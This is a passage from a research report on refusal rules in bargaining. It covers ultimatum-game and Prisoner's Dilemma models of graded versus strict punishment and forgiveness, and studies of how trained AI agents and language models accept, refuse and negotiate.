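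*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) models a renewable resource that the proposer owns. Agreements use it up, and failed deals let it recover. If the resource regrows quickly, fairness mostly prevails. If it regrows slowly, low offers to responders with high demands become common whenever the resource is depleted. These deals fail, which restores the resource, and fairer agreements follow. Refusal has a material benefit here because it increases the amount to be divided next time. The responders still accept or refuse with certainty, so the model can't be used to work out which offers an agent should refuse only some of the time.

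### Matching the other side's cooperation

In many repeated dealings, an agent can cooperate a little less instead of simply accepting or refusing. In *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, André and Day (2007) study pairs who repeatedly give each other help, in any amount, where giving lowers the giver's own payoff. Each agent's rule sets how much it gives based on what its partner gave last time. If the rule has slope R, a partner who gives one unit less gets R units less in return.

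A partner who cuts its help slightly saves the marginal cost, c, and loses R times the marginal benefit, b. A population can therefore be in equilibrium only if

R × b = c

Small deviations then bring no gain or loss, much as a proposer breaks even against a graded rule with m at 0. But many combinations satisfy the equation. In the paper's simulations, an amount d of help adds 2d to the receiver's payoff and subtracts d² from the giver's. Then b is 2, c is 2d, and the condition becomes R = d. Agents with a slope of 0.5 can settle on giving 0.5, which leaves each with 0.75, while agents with a slope of 1 can settle on giving 1 and get 1 each, the most that equal partners can get.

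André and Day show that only a slope of 1, where partners match each other exactly, can resist all small mutants. Suppose a population has a slope of 0.5, and a few mutants appear with a slope of 0.9 who give 0.501 when they meet a resident. The resident responds with 0.5005, which leaves the mutant worse off by one millionth. When two mutants meet, they raise each other's giving to 0.5055, and each gains about 0.0055. Residents also gain a little from meeting mutants, but the mutants do better than the residents once they make up more than about one agent in 4,000. The same thing can happen at any other slope except 1.

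An agent that exactly matches its partner responds to a small shortfall with an equally small one. If one partner gives 0.98 where 1 is best for both, the other also gives 0.98, and each loses 0.0004. An agent with a hard cutoff at 1 would stop helping altogether. Exact matching is the clearest evolutionary support for graded rules, but the evidence comes from a game unlike the ultimatum game. Here partners can reduce help by any amount, and both stay close to the best outcome if they make the same small cut, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game can only accept or destroy a fixed offer.

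The result also depends on long relationships that settle into a stable pattern, and the main proof leaves out errors, which exact matching cannot correct. Suppose both partners mean to give 1, but one misreads the other's gift as 0.9 and responds with 0.9. From then on the two average 0.95, and further mistakes add up. André and Day suggest moving only part of the way towards the partner's last gift. If partners close a tenth of the difference each time, the same misreading permanently reduces help by only 0.005. However, they also react more slowly to a partner who really has stopped cooperating.

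Slower adjustment delays the wandering but doesn't end it. Help recovers after an error only if at least one side gives more than it has just received, and a partner who deliberately gives very little can then exploit that side. André and Day say that their model can't predict which rules would evolve in that case. They also introduced exact matching by hand in 1% of mutations, because it never took over in earlier simulations that waited for it to arise by chance. They argue that such a simple rule would appear often in nature.

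Le and Boyd (2007), in *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reach a less encouraging conclusion from a limited set of strategies. A generous strategy earns the highest possible payoff when paired with itself and is stable near the equilibrium, but uncooperative strategies can always invade at the equilibrium itself. In computer simulations, the outcome ranged from a lasting mixture of cooperative types to a complete collapse of cooperation, depending on the size of the mutations.

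Generosity helps in Le and Boyd's model because it raises contributions to the most efficient level, which it would do even if nobody made mistakes. Wahl and Nowak (1999) did include errors in their model in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*. They found that the cooperative strategies able to resist defectors start by giving a lot, always give more than the partner just gave, and give the maximum only if the partner does. Simulations are the main way to study how well such forgiving strategies do under heavier noise or in groups where members can punish each other.

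### Is the exact graded rule stable?

None of these models includes the graded rule with margin m, so none establishes that it is evolutionarily stable. In the models of Gale and Rand, each responder has a hard cutoff. The probabilistic models fix the acceptance curve or its width in advance, and André and Day's agents adjust their help instead of refusing it.

A small calculation suggests that the rule isn't stable as it stands. Suppose nearly all responders use a graded rule with f at 0.5 and m at 0.1. Half the proposers sincerely demand 0.52 and never change. The others act strategically, offering half unless they recognise a more lenient responder, which happens with probability r, and then taking advantage of it. The table shows how three lenient mutants would do compared with the ordinary responders.

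| Mutant | Gain per sincere proposer | Loss per calculating proposer who recognises it | Spreads if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.020 | 0.50 | r is below 4% |
| Moves f to 0.52 | 0.020 | 0.02 | always |
| Lowers m to 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 | always |

The graded rule keeps out complete pushovers very well. If ordinary responders used a hard cutoff at 0.5 instead, they would lose 0.48 with every sincere proposer, and pushovers would spread unless calculating proposers recognised them at least 96% of the time. When honest standards differ slightly, responders with a hard cutoff lose so much that almost any more flexible rule will replace theirs.

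Small concessions, however, can spread. A responder who adopts the sincere proposers' standard gets all their deals and loses only 0.02 to calculating proposers who notice the concession. If only a tenth of proposers were sincere, this mutant would spread when r was below about 11%. The standard can therefore move gradually towards whatever many honest partners already demand.

The margin erodes even more easily, because a proposer who knows f will still offer half when m is 0.01. Only proposers who are unsure of the responder's standard, and who can tell a small margin from a larger one, would punish a mutant with a small margin by demanding more. Without them the margin shrinks towards zero, which leaves the population exposed to proposers who hope to meet a responder who will accept a low offer.

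## How much cooperation survives noise in simulations and experiments?

Agents who exactly match each other's help can't correct a mistake, as André and Day acknowledged. Neither can tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. When moves sometimes go wrong, a player does much better by forgiving some defections, and the right amount of forgiveness is calculated in almost the same way as the graded rule. The evidence for gradual penalties is more mixed in groups whose members can punish each other.

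### How much should a player forgive?

In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate until one makes a mistake. If one defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and they take turns defecting until another mistake changes the pattern. Over a very long game, each averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose by tossing coins. A lower error rate only delays this loss, and Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

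Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and forgives a defection with probability q. To find how large q can safely be, call the payoffs R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for a lone defector and S for its victim. A partner who defects once gains T − R. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − q, which costs it R − S if it has gone back to cooperating. A partner who defects in every round averages qT + (1 − q)P instead of R. Neither kind of defection pays as long as q is no larger than

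the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first expression is 1/3 and the second is 1/2, so a player can safely forgive a third of defections.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached the same figure in 1992 by simulating evolution. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated their simulation with 121 strategies, none of which cooperated or defected with complete certainty. Uncooperative strategies spread first, but a slightly error-prone tit for tat had displaced them by the 250th generation. Strategies that forgave 10%, 20% and then 30% of defections replaced it in turn, and evolution stopped there.

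The long-run rate of cooperation is easy to calculate. Let e be the chance that a move comes out wrong, and h the chance that a player cooperates after a defection, whether it meant to or not. If both players use the same strategy and cooperate a fraction c of the time, then

c = (1 − e)c + h(1 − c), so c = h/(h + e)

Tit for tat cooperates after a defection only by mistake, so its chance of doing so, h, equals the error rate, e, and the cooperation rate, c, is one half for any error rate. If a player means to forgive a third of defections and 1% of its moves go wrong, h is about 0.337 and c is 0.337/0.347, or 97%.

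| Both players forgive | 0.1% of moves go wrong | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tit for tat) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% of defections | 99.0% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| A third | 99.7% | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Two thirds | 99.9% | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The nearest thing to a hard cutoff in this game is a "grim" player, who never cooperates again after a single defection. If 1% of moves go wrong, two grim players have only a 13% chance of getting through 100 rounds without a defection.

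### Forgiveness as graded punishment

A defector gains 2 points but loses 3 if its partner retaliates, so generous tit for tat retaliates against two thirds of defections, just enough to cancel the gain on average. With a margin of zero, the graded rule sets its chance of refusal the same way.

The formula's resemblance to a graded rule is hard to see in most simulations because every defection in them is equally tempting. If a lone defector got 4 points instead of 5, a player using the formula could forgive two thirds of defections, and at 3.1 points the player could forgive 95%. A player who applied the formula to offences of different sizes would be following a graded rule.

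The same equations cover both mistakes and differing standards, although the two are distinct. Suppose that nobody makes mistakes and two players follow the same strategy, except that one sincerely believes it may defect in one out of every 50 rounds in which it would otherwise return cooperation. The table, calculated for this report, shows what happens in a long game.

| Extra defections one player thinks fair | Cooperation, tit for tat | Cooperation, forgiving a third | That player's average score | Partner's average score |
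|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 97.1% | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| 5% | 0 | 92.9% | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| 10% | 0 | 86.6% | 2.98 | 2.71 |

(The scores are for players who forgive a third of defections. Under tit for tat, both scores fall to 1.)

With tit for tat, even a 2% disagreement eventually destroys all cooperation. Occasional mistakes would help, because a player who cooperates by accident can restart cooperation. If 1% of moves were also mistakes, the pair would cooperate about a third of the time. With forgiveness, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the disagreement. The player with the more convenient standard loses almost nothing, and its partner bears nearly all of the loss, as a responder with zero margin does.

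### Noisy tournaments

How well forgiveness works depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995) used tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis to compare three responses to mistakes in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Generous tit for tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, but a "contrite" version did even better against players that had. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without hitting back, so the pair soon return to cooperating without having to forgive deliberate defections. The third strategy, Pavlov, which changes its move whenever its last payoff was low, was not robust.

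Contrition works because the player at fault knows it made a mistake, so it is much less useful in a dispute about fairness. A laboratory that sincerely thinks it deserves 52 hours out of 100 won't think it has made a mistake, and will take a refusal as unprovoked.

Wu's co-author, the political scientist Robert Axelrod, had made tit for tat famous in the 1980s with two tournaments for computer programs. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original code for all 63 entries working again. Tit for tat won 63% of their 25,000 reruns. When they gave each move a 1% chance of being reversed, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit for tat finished below tenth place. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen came tenth. It includes rules for escaping mutual defection and stops cooperating with partners that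 seem random or hostile.

In the noisy rerun, however, strategies that cooperated less than their partners tended to do better, and the winner cooperated 61% of the time, a little less than average. Knight and colleagues note that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since many entrants would have added error correction if the rules had mentioned noise. Generous tit for tat also wasn't among the 63 entries. When Knight and colleagues added it and several newer strategies to a tournament without noise, another generous strategy came first, generous tit for tat came third, and tit for tat came fourth.

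Forgiveness can also limit the damage from errors of memory. In Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, each agent plays several partners at once and sometimes treats one of them as it should have treated another. Among 24 tit-for-tat players on a grid, a single agent that always defects eventually ends all cooperation, because its victims sometimes retaliate against their other partners, and the defection spreads. If the 24 instead forgive a third of defections, only the defector's neighbours suffer much.

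Reiter and colleagues also asked which level of forgiveness gives the cooperators the largest advantage over the defector. As agents mix up their partners more often, the best level first rises and then falls. Some forgiveness keeps quarrels from spreading, but once confusion is so common that they spread anyway, denying the defector its gains matters more.

All these games offer only two moves. In *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021), players choose any level of cooperation between 0 and 1 and can revise it at random moments before a deadline. The payoffs are the same as in André and Day's simulations. As mistakes become more frequent, players who limit their retaliation do increasingly well compared with players who never forgive. Neither this study nor the tournaments involve different standards, except that the tournament programmers had different ideas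 about when to retaliate.

### Strict and graduated punishment in groups

*Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) compares sharp and gradual penalties in a simulation of 2,500 agents with different standards on a 50 × 50 grid. In groups of four, each agent contributes between 0 and 1 to a common pot. The pot triples and the group shares it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.75 of each unit it puts in. Members can then pay to punish each other, and the punished agent loses ten times what the punisher pays.

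Each agent has a threshold for how much others should contribute. If another agent contributes a fraction k of the threshold, the agent imposes a fraction exp(−kᵃ) of its maximum punishment, where a is its strictness. The table shows how the punishment depends on a.

| Contribution as a share of the threshold | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 9.2 | a = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
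| 90% | 44% | 48% | 68% | 100% |
| 98% | 38% | 39% | 44% | 100% |
| 102% | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0 |
| 110% | 30% | 26% | 9% | 0 |
| 150% | 11% | 3% | 0 | 0 |

At a = 1000, the punishment is as sharp as a hard cutoff, with the maximum for an agent 2% below the threshold and none for an agent 2% above it. At a = 2, the same two agents get nearly equal punishments. This version is not quite the graded rule, because it also punishes agents who meet the threshold, while a graded responder always accepts a fair offer.

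Contributions, thresholds and the severity of punishment all start at zero and evolve. Agents with low scores are more likely to die, and a randomly chosen agent's offspring replaces each one that does. In one condition, agents always play their neighbours, and the replacement is a neighbour's offspring. In the other, partners and replacements come from the whole population. An earlier report in Japanese, Shimao and Nakamaru (2010), *公共財ゲームにおける罰の厳格性と空間構造からの影響*, gives the average contributions over 50 runs of a million generations each.

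| Partners | No punishment | Graduated, a = 2 | Strict, a = 1000 | Strictness evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.89, with a near 9.2 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.89, with a near 3.0 |

Strict punishment works very well among neighbours because an agent keeps meeting the same few thresholds. When one agent becomes more demanding, its neighbours must contribute more or suffer the full penalty, and contributions and thresholds rise together. With random partners, a strict punisher often takes the largest possible loss to punish an agent it won't meet again. The punished agent can't adapt to that threshold either, because its next partners will have different ones.

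Gradual penalties also reward small improvements. Suppose an agent contributes 0.3 and most thresholds are near 0.8. Under strict punishment, it gains nothing by raising its contribution to 0.4, since everyone still punishes it in full. Under gradual punishment with a = 2, the same increase cuts its punishment from 87% of the maximum to 78%. This difference matters in simulations where contributions evolve in small steps. Consistent with this, Shimao and Nakamaru's mathematical analysis of random matching shows that contributions under strict punishment can settle at a high level only if they start high enough.

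When strictness evolved, it didn't approach 1000 in either condition. With random partners, the evolved rule produced slightly more cooperation than the imposed graduated one. Among neighbours, it produced less than the imposed strict one, so evolution did not maximise cooperation there. A strictness of 9.2 still treats a 2% shortfall mildly, at 44% of the maximum, compared with 30% for an agent 2% above the line.

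This simulation is unusually relevant here because its agents differ in their standards but never make errors. However, punishment in it is much more attractive than refusing an offer in the ultimatum game. A punisher takes away ten times what it gives up, while a responder who refuses a 52:48 split gives up 48 to take away 52. Weakening a neighbour also makes room for the punisher's own offspring, which offsets part of the punisher's loss. According to the mathematical analysis, severity and thresholds are sure to rise with random partners if the damage is more than eight times the punisher's loss, eight being the number of opponents. Refusing an offer over a small disagreement has a much lower ratio of damage to loss. The averages also count only contributions and don't deduct what the agents lose by punishing and being punished.

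Having fixed neighbours can also favour forgiveness. When Grim put error-prone players on a grid and let each copy its most successful neighbour, the best strategy forgave two thirds of defections, twice as many as in a mixed population. A partner could exploit that much forgiveness, but neighbours copy successful exploiters, which are soon surrounded by other exploiters. Grim's players made mistakes and had no separate way to punish, so the two simulations differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

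### Should a larger offence bring a larger fine?

A central authority may have more control over penalties than individual partners do. Iwasa and Lee (2013), in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, argue that fines should grow with the offence when resource users differ. In their model, such fines can maximise the total payoff.

A single threshold works well only when people are alike. Suppose each extra day of fishing costs the rest of a village 3. One fisher would gain 5 from a first extra day and 1 from each day after that, while the others would gain only 1 from any extra day. A fine of 3 per extra day would let the first fisher take the valuable day and deter all other extra fishing. A single fixed fine, however many extra days are taken, can't do this. If it is small enough for the valuable day to be worthwhile, the fisher may as well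 stay out all week, and if it is large, the fisher gives up a day worth more than it costs the village. If everyone had one valuable day, the village could add a day to the quota and heavily fine anything beyond it.

This supports the graded rule where honest agents have different reasons for asking for more. But Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, point out that Iwasa and Lee's model is static and leaves out the cost of punishing. Their own model includes that cost and lets strategies compete. Its 100 agents meet in groups of four, and each either contributes a tenth of its endowment or contributes nothing. If fewer than three contribute, everyone in the group may lose what they have left. Some contributors also pay a tax to support an institution that fines defectors.

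In the graduated version, the fine depends on how many members of the group defect. A lone defector pays about half as much as each defector pays when all four members defect. When the risk of disaster is low, groups reach their goal more than three times as often with graduated fines and taxes as with fixed ones. Graduated fines alone produce more contributors but hardly any more supporters of the institution. When the taxes are graduated too, supporters pay very little while nearly everyone contributes, so the institution survives.

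The word "graduated" is misleading if we apply this result to refusals, because each agent contributes in full or not at all, so there are no small offences to treat leniently. The agents don't differ in their standards of fairness and never misread a contribution, although they make errors when copying each other. Couto and colleagues also found that groups succeeded even more often when the fine rose more steeply with the number of defectors. The advantage comes from enforcement that costs little when few agents defect. A responder already has that advantage under both graded and threshold rules, because it never gives up money to refuse an offer it considers fair.

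Battu (2021), in *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators*, combined different standards with mistakes. Each of 100 agents contributes if enough others contributed in the previous round, and the number it requires is its threshold. Agents with low thresholds are the most willing to contribute. After three rounds, agents meet in random pairs, and one may punish the other with probability

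1/[1 + exp(−sensitivity × gap)]

where the gap is how far the other's threshold exceeds its own. An agent with a sensitivity of 1 punishes a partner whose threshold is higher by 1 about 73% of the time, and a partner whose threshold is higher by 5 more than 99% of the time. For some levels of punishment, cooperation became stable and "generous" punishers did better than strict ones. They nearly always punished selfish agents but often let occasional free riders off.

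Since thresholds run from 0 to 100, the leniency applies only to very small gaps. An agent punishes a partner half the time even when their thresholds are identical, whereas a graded responder would never refuse such a partner. The same sensitivity governs how reliably an agent follows its rule for contributing and how accurately it copies successful agents. An agent might therefore become a lenient punisher because that sensitivity benefited it when contributing or copying.

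### Experiments with people

People may react very differently to a random fine than to a smaller certain one, though Schelling treated the two as interchangeable. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2021) had 320 people play an online game in groups of four and reshuffled the groups after each of the 20 paid rounds. Each player received 10 coins a round and could contribute some to a common pot, which doubled before the group divided it equally. Players then saw each other's contributions and could pay to reduce each other's income.

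In the control group, each coin spent on punishment took 3 coins from the victim. In the noisiest version, each coin took a random amount between 0 and 6, again averaging 3.

| | Fixed penalty | Noisiest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Players who punished somebody in a round | 35% | 53% |
| Coins spent on punishment per round | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Spent on punishing people who had contributed more | 0.42 | 0.93 |
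| Players who contributed at least 8 coins | 62% | 31% |
| Average payoff per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |

Each member of a group that never contributed or punished would have kept 10 coins. Punishment therefore used up nearly all the gains from cooperation even when the penalty was fixed, and with the noisiest penalty people were much worse off than if they had done nothing. Many responded to the noise by contributing about half their coins. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that unpredictable penalties feel unfair and provoke spite, though they did not design the experiment to test this. They mention earlier research that found no effect of this kind of uncertainty on cooperation or on the likelihood of punishing.

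The players could see every contribution accurately. They presumably had different ideas about how much to contribute, but nobody measured those ideas. The experiment still gives a reason to be cautious about randomizing refusals with human partners. A responder who refuses a 52:48 split one time in 26 imposes a far more variable penalty than any in this experiment, since the proposer usually loses nothing and occasionally loses everything. The comparison isn't exact, because a graded responder leaves the decision to punish to chance, while here people chose to punish and chance determined the size of the penalty.

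In 2003, James Andreoni, Marco Castillo and Ragan Petrie used a game that lets responders refuse partially without randomizing. In their convex ultimatum game, the proposer chooses what percentage of the pie each player gets, and the responder then chooses the size of the pie, up to a fixed maximum. Choosing the maximum is equivalent to accepting the offer, choosing zero is equivalent to refusing it, and the responder can choose any size in between. A responder who cares only about money never shrinks the pie, so the standard prediction is the same as in the ordinary ultimatum game. About half the participants behaved as if only money mattered, and the others showed some preference for fairness.

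The game lets a responder follow the graded rule without randomizing, for example by shrinking the pie by a sixth after a 6:4 offer instead of refusing one time in six. Participants used their own standards of fairness, and the experimenters added no errors. The game is useful here mainly because it lets researchers distinguish a person who slightly dislikes an offer from one who would rather destroy the whole pie, which they can't do from an ordinary refusal.

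Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared resources such as fisheries, recommended sanctions that become more severe as a person's violations accumulate. Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, tested this in a laboratory game that compared graduated with strict sanctions. The results supported graduated sanctions in the long term, and partly supported letting participants choose the type of sanction instead of imposing it on them. The experiment did not give participants known differences in their standards of fairness.

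Escalating penalties suit honest mistakes, because someone who slips once gets a mild penalty and then follows the rule again, but they are much less suitable for honest disagreements. A proposer who sincerely thinks 52:48 is fair will make the same offer every time and build up a long record of violations. If a responder starts with a refusal rate of about 4% and doubles it after each such offer, it will refuse the sixth one for certain. By then the responder has returned to a hard cutoff, and it still can't use the record to distinguish a sincere proposer from a determined exploiter, because both are consistent.

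### The untested prediction

None of these studies set two agents' standards a known, small distance apart and compared how much each refusal rule lost. Shimao and Nakamaru came closest, but the differences between their agents arose by mutation and kept changing. The experiments recorded what people did without first finding out what they thought was fair. The earlier calculation predicts that a graded rule with a small margin loses about twice the gap, while a hard cutoff at the responder's fair share loses the whole deal, but this has not been tested on people.

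People might do better than the calculation implies. A sincere proposer may come down from 52 to 50 after one refusal, which would make a hard cutoff much less wasteful in repeated dealings, but it may instead take offence and ask for 55. The best margin also depends on what fraction of low offers are sincere, which an experiment can't measure if it records only the offers.

A modified version of Housman's bargaining exercise could compare graded and threshold refusal rules when people honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose two people divide $10, and one of them gets 40 cents if the talks fail. Halving the money gives that person $5.00, and halving the surplus gives $5.20, so two honest people can disagree by 2% of the pie. A fallback of $1 would widen the gap to 5%, and $2 would widen it to 10%. The experimenter could privately ask each person what split is fair before they know which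 side they will be on. Responders would then use either a hard cutoff or a graded rule that shrinks the pie. Repeating the game with the same pairs would show whether sincere proposers change their offers after a refusal.

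## How do trained AI agents behave when their standards differ?

Experimenters can train an AI agent to follow a particular standard of fairness, which they can't easily do with a person. Stastny and colleagues did this in 2021, in what appears to be the first systematic study of bargaining between agents trained separately on different standards. Later research has mostly used language models, and researchers have to infer those models' standards from the offers the models make and refuse.

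### Agents trained on different standards

Each agent's standard was a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the pair. One function was the sum of the two agents' rewards. The other was that sum minus a penalty for inequality between the agents.

In the main game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. They can collect a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Each agent can also collect "disagreement" coins of its own colour by itself. If the standard is to maximise the total benefit, both agents should go for the cooperation coins every time. Under a standard that counts inequality as bad, the agent that benefits less should sometimes take a disagreement coin without being punished.

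The table gives results for agents trained separately and then paired. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed.

| First agent's standard | Second: total | Second: less inequality | Second: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

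Conflicting standards reduced the score to 0.12 in one pairing but left it at 0.92 in the reverse one, probably because each standard favours one position in the game. In the low-scoring pairing, each agent would hold the standard that favours its own position, so their claims would be incompatible. With the standards swapped, each would hold the one that favours its partner, and neither would object to getting more than it thought fair.

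Making one agent flexible recovered most of the loss. When the second agent in the bad pairing accepted either standard, the score rose to 0.69, compared with 0.82 for two agents that both maximised the total. When the first agent accepted either standard instead, the score rose to 0.91, compared with 0.95 for two agents that both disliked inequality.

Standards can also differ by accident. Stastny and colleagues tested a second learning method, in which agents anticipate how their partners will learn and have no explicit welfare function. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from different training runs cooperated with each other. In the repeated game where matching choices give payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, different runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. Two developers could therefore use the same algorithm and still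 produce agents with incompatible standards.

### A sharp punishment

In the coin game, the agents with explicit standards use a version of tit for tat that Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich designed in 2017. Each agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing. It compares the reward from its partner's actual move with the reward from the move it considers cooperative. If it detects defection, it switches to the punishing policy, which minimizes the partner's reward.

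The agent therefore switches sharply to punishment. It simulates 20 steps ahead to compute how long the punishment should last, so the length can vary, but it has no milder punishment for a small offence. Its detection of defection is also imperfect. In early tests, estimating a move's effect from long simulations added so much noise that agents detected defection where there was none, so the researchers adopted a simpler comparison.

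Punishment for defection explains much of the damage from conflicting standards in the coin game, where agents sometimes mistook a partner's honest attempt to follow another standard for defection. The flexible agents first check whether the partner seems to be following another standard on their list. If so, they choose a standard from the list again at random, and punish only what they still regard as defection.

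The random choice acts as a gradual concession. Suppose two flexible agents play the matching game and choose again after each failure. If each picks either standard half the time, they need two attempts on average to match. If each picks its own favourite 90% of the time, they match on only 18% of attempts and need between five and six on average. An agent can thus favour its own standard and still eventually reach agreement, but a partner with a fixed standard will always get that standard adopted in the end. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robustness.

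They also prove a limit on how well unexploitable agents can do. Suppose each agent's policy is in equilibrium with a partner that shares its standard. When agents with different standards meet, neither can get more than a partner sharing the other's standard would get, since otherwise that partner would have a reason to deviate. In the matching game, if the first agent wants the outcome that gives them 4 and 1 and the second wants 2 each, the most they can get is 2 and 1. This matches Armstrong's proposal that each side get what the other thinks it deserves. They could reach these payoffs by matching on each option a third of the time and failing to match in the remaining third.

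Agents with sharp punishments can do much worse than this limit. A second proof covers agents that cooperate until their partner first deviates, then permanently minimise its payoff. In repeated games that meet certain conditions, these agents do perfectly well with partners that share their standard, but two agents with different standards end up punishing each other forever. A developer who tested each agent only against copies of itself would miss this problem.

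### What language models accept and refuse

An average refusal rate doesn't show whether a model has a minimum offer it will accept, so *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on a fixed schedule of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Refusing earned the responder nothing in one version and 40 points in the other, where a responder maximizing its points would refuse any offer below 40. The table shows the thresholds for some of the models.

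| Model | Threshold when refusing pays 0 | Threshold when refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | accepts everything | accepts everything |

Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points even when it could have had 40 by refusing. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B refused nearly every offer when refusing earned them nothing. R1-Distill-7B, the only model trained to reason, had the steepest and most sensible curve. When refusing earned 40 points, it refused offers of up to 37 points over 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above.

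A responder with a standard of fairness might behave differently from R1-Distill. With a fallback of 40, the surplus is 60, so a responder that insisted on half of it would need a total of 70 and would refuse every offer on the schedule. The test can show whether a model responds to its own payoffs, but not whether its standard is reasonable.

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3 refused too little and too erratically for Bin Tareaf to locate a threshold when refusing earned 40. Their unsystematic refusals don't fit a graded rule, under which refusals would become steadily less frequent as the offer improved. The lack of a clear threshold alone wouldn't rule out a graded rule, because one with f at one half and m at 0 accepts more than half of all offers of 10 points and so has no obvious boundary either. The twelve models tested are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results are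 weak evidence about the strongest systems.

A larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, behaved as though it had a hard cutoff at its fallback payoff. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of the model represented different groups, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One copy chose a plan, all three voted, and a single "no" left every group with its fallback payoff. The voters approved all 37 plans that helped everyone. In the other 83 cases, the representative of the group that would have lost points always voted no. The voters could have been indifferent to fairness, since we can't tell from this experiment whether any of them would have refused a small gain while another group took a large one.

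The copy choosing the plan often failed to anticipate the veto. Two of the four available plans helped everyone, so a random choice would have succeeded half the time. The model chose one of those two plans in only 6 of 60 games, or in 31 when Ali showed it how many groups would gain from each plan. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found a similar weakness when they compared ten leading models. Only five offered more when the other side could refuse than when it had to accept any offer. Neither a graded nor a sharp refusal rule can deter the other five from making low offers.

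### Standards that change with the prompt

A language model's standard also depends on the description of the game. Araujo and Uhlig tested six models with stakes from $10 to $10,000. At $10, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of the money when playing for itself but recommended about 20% when advising a human. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B offered about 27 percentage points more if the responder was human, while Gemma 3 27B offered about 24 points less. Most of the models offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Llama 3.2 3B cut its offers by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

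In a revised version of the study, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the very generous offers reflect a perceived risk of refusal, so the offers don't necessarily match the models' standards of fairness. A model that offers 70% may be bad at predicting what responders accept.

Responders are sensitive to prompts too. According to the literature summary in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies found that models refuse low offers unless they are prompted to be purely rational maximisers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested refused unfair offers more often after a prompt that induced sadness or disgust. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, had much less effect. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) found little difference between temperatures of 0.2 and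 0.8, and some of their models hardly varied at all.

The wording of a prompt can impose a type of refusal rule. The ultimatum game prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the responder for its "minimum acceptable offer" and states that the responder will refuse anything lower. Any single answer is therefore a hard cutoff. A researcher could still test for a graded rule by asking the same model many times and checking whether the cutoff varies, since a graded rule is equivalent to a cutoff chosen at random.

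### How often do two models fail to agree?

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a deal in 96.7% of its negotiations as a buyer and 91.7% as a seller, averaged over five opponents. Its slow concessions as a seller were associated with a large share of the gains but also the lowest deal rate of any seller. OpenAI's o3 started with an ambitious price and conceded enough to close, which gave it both a large share and a high deal rate.

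Failures were much more common in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), where language models bargained on behalf of vehicles. They failed to reach agreement in 330 of 1,080 trials (31%). Every failed negotiation included an escalating conflict, compared with 2.7% of the successful ones. This doesn't prove that escalation caused the failures, since both could have followed from incompatible aims.

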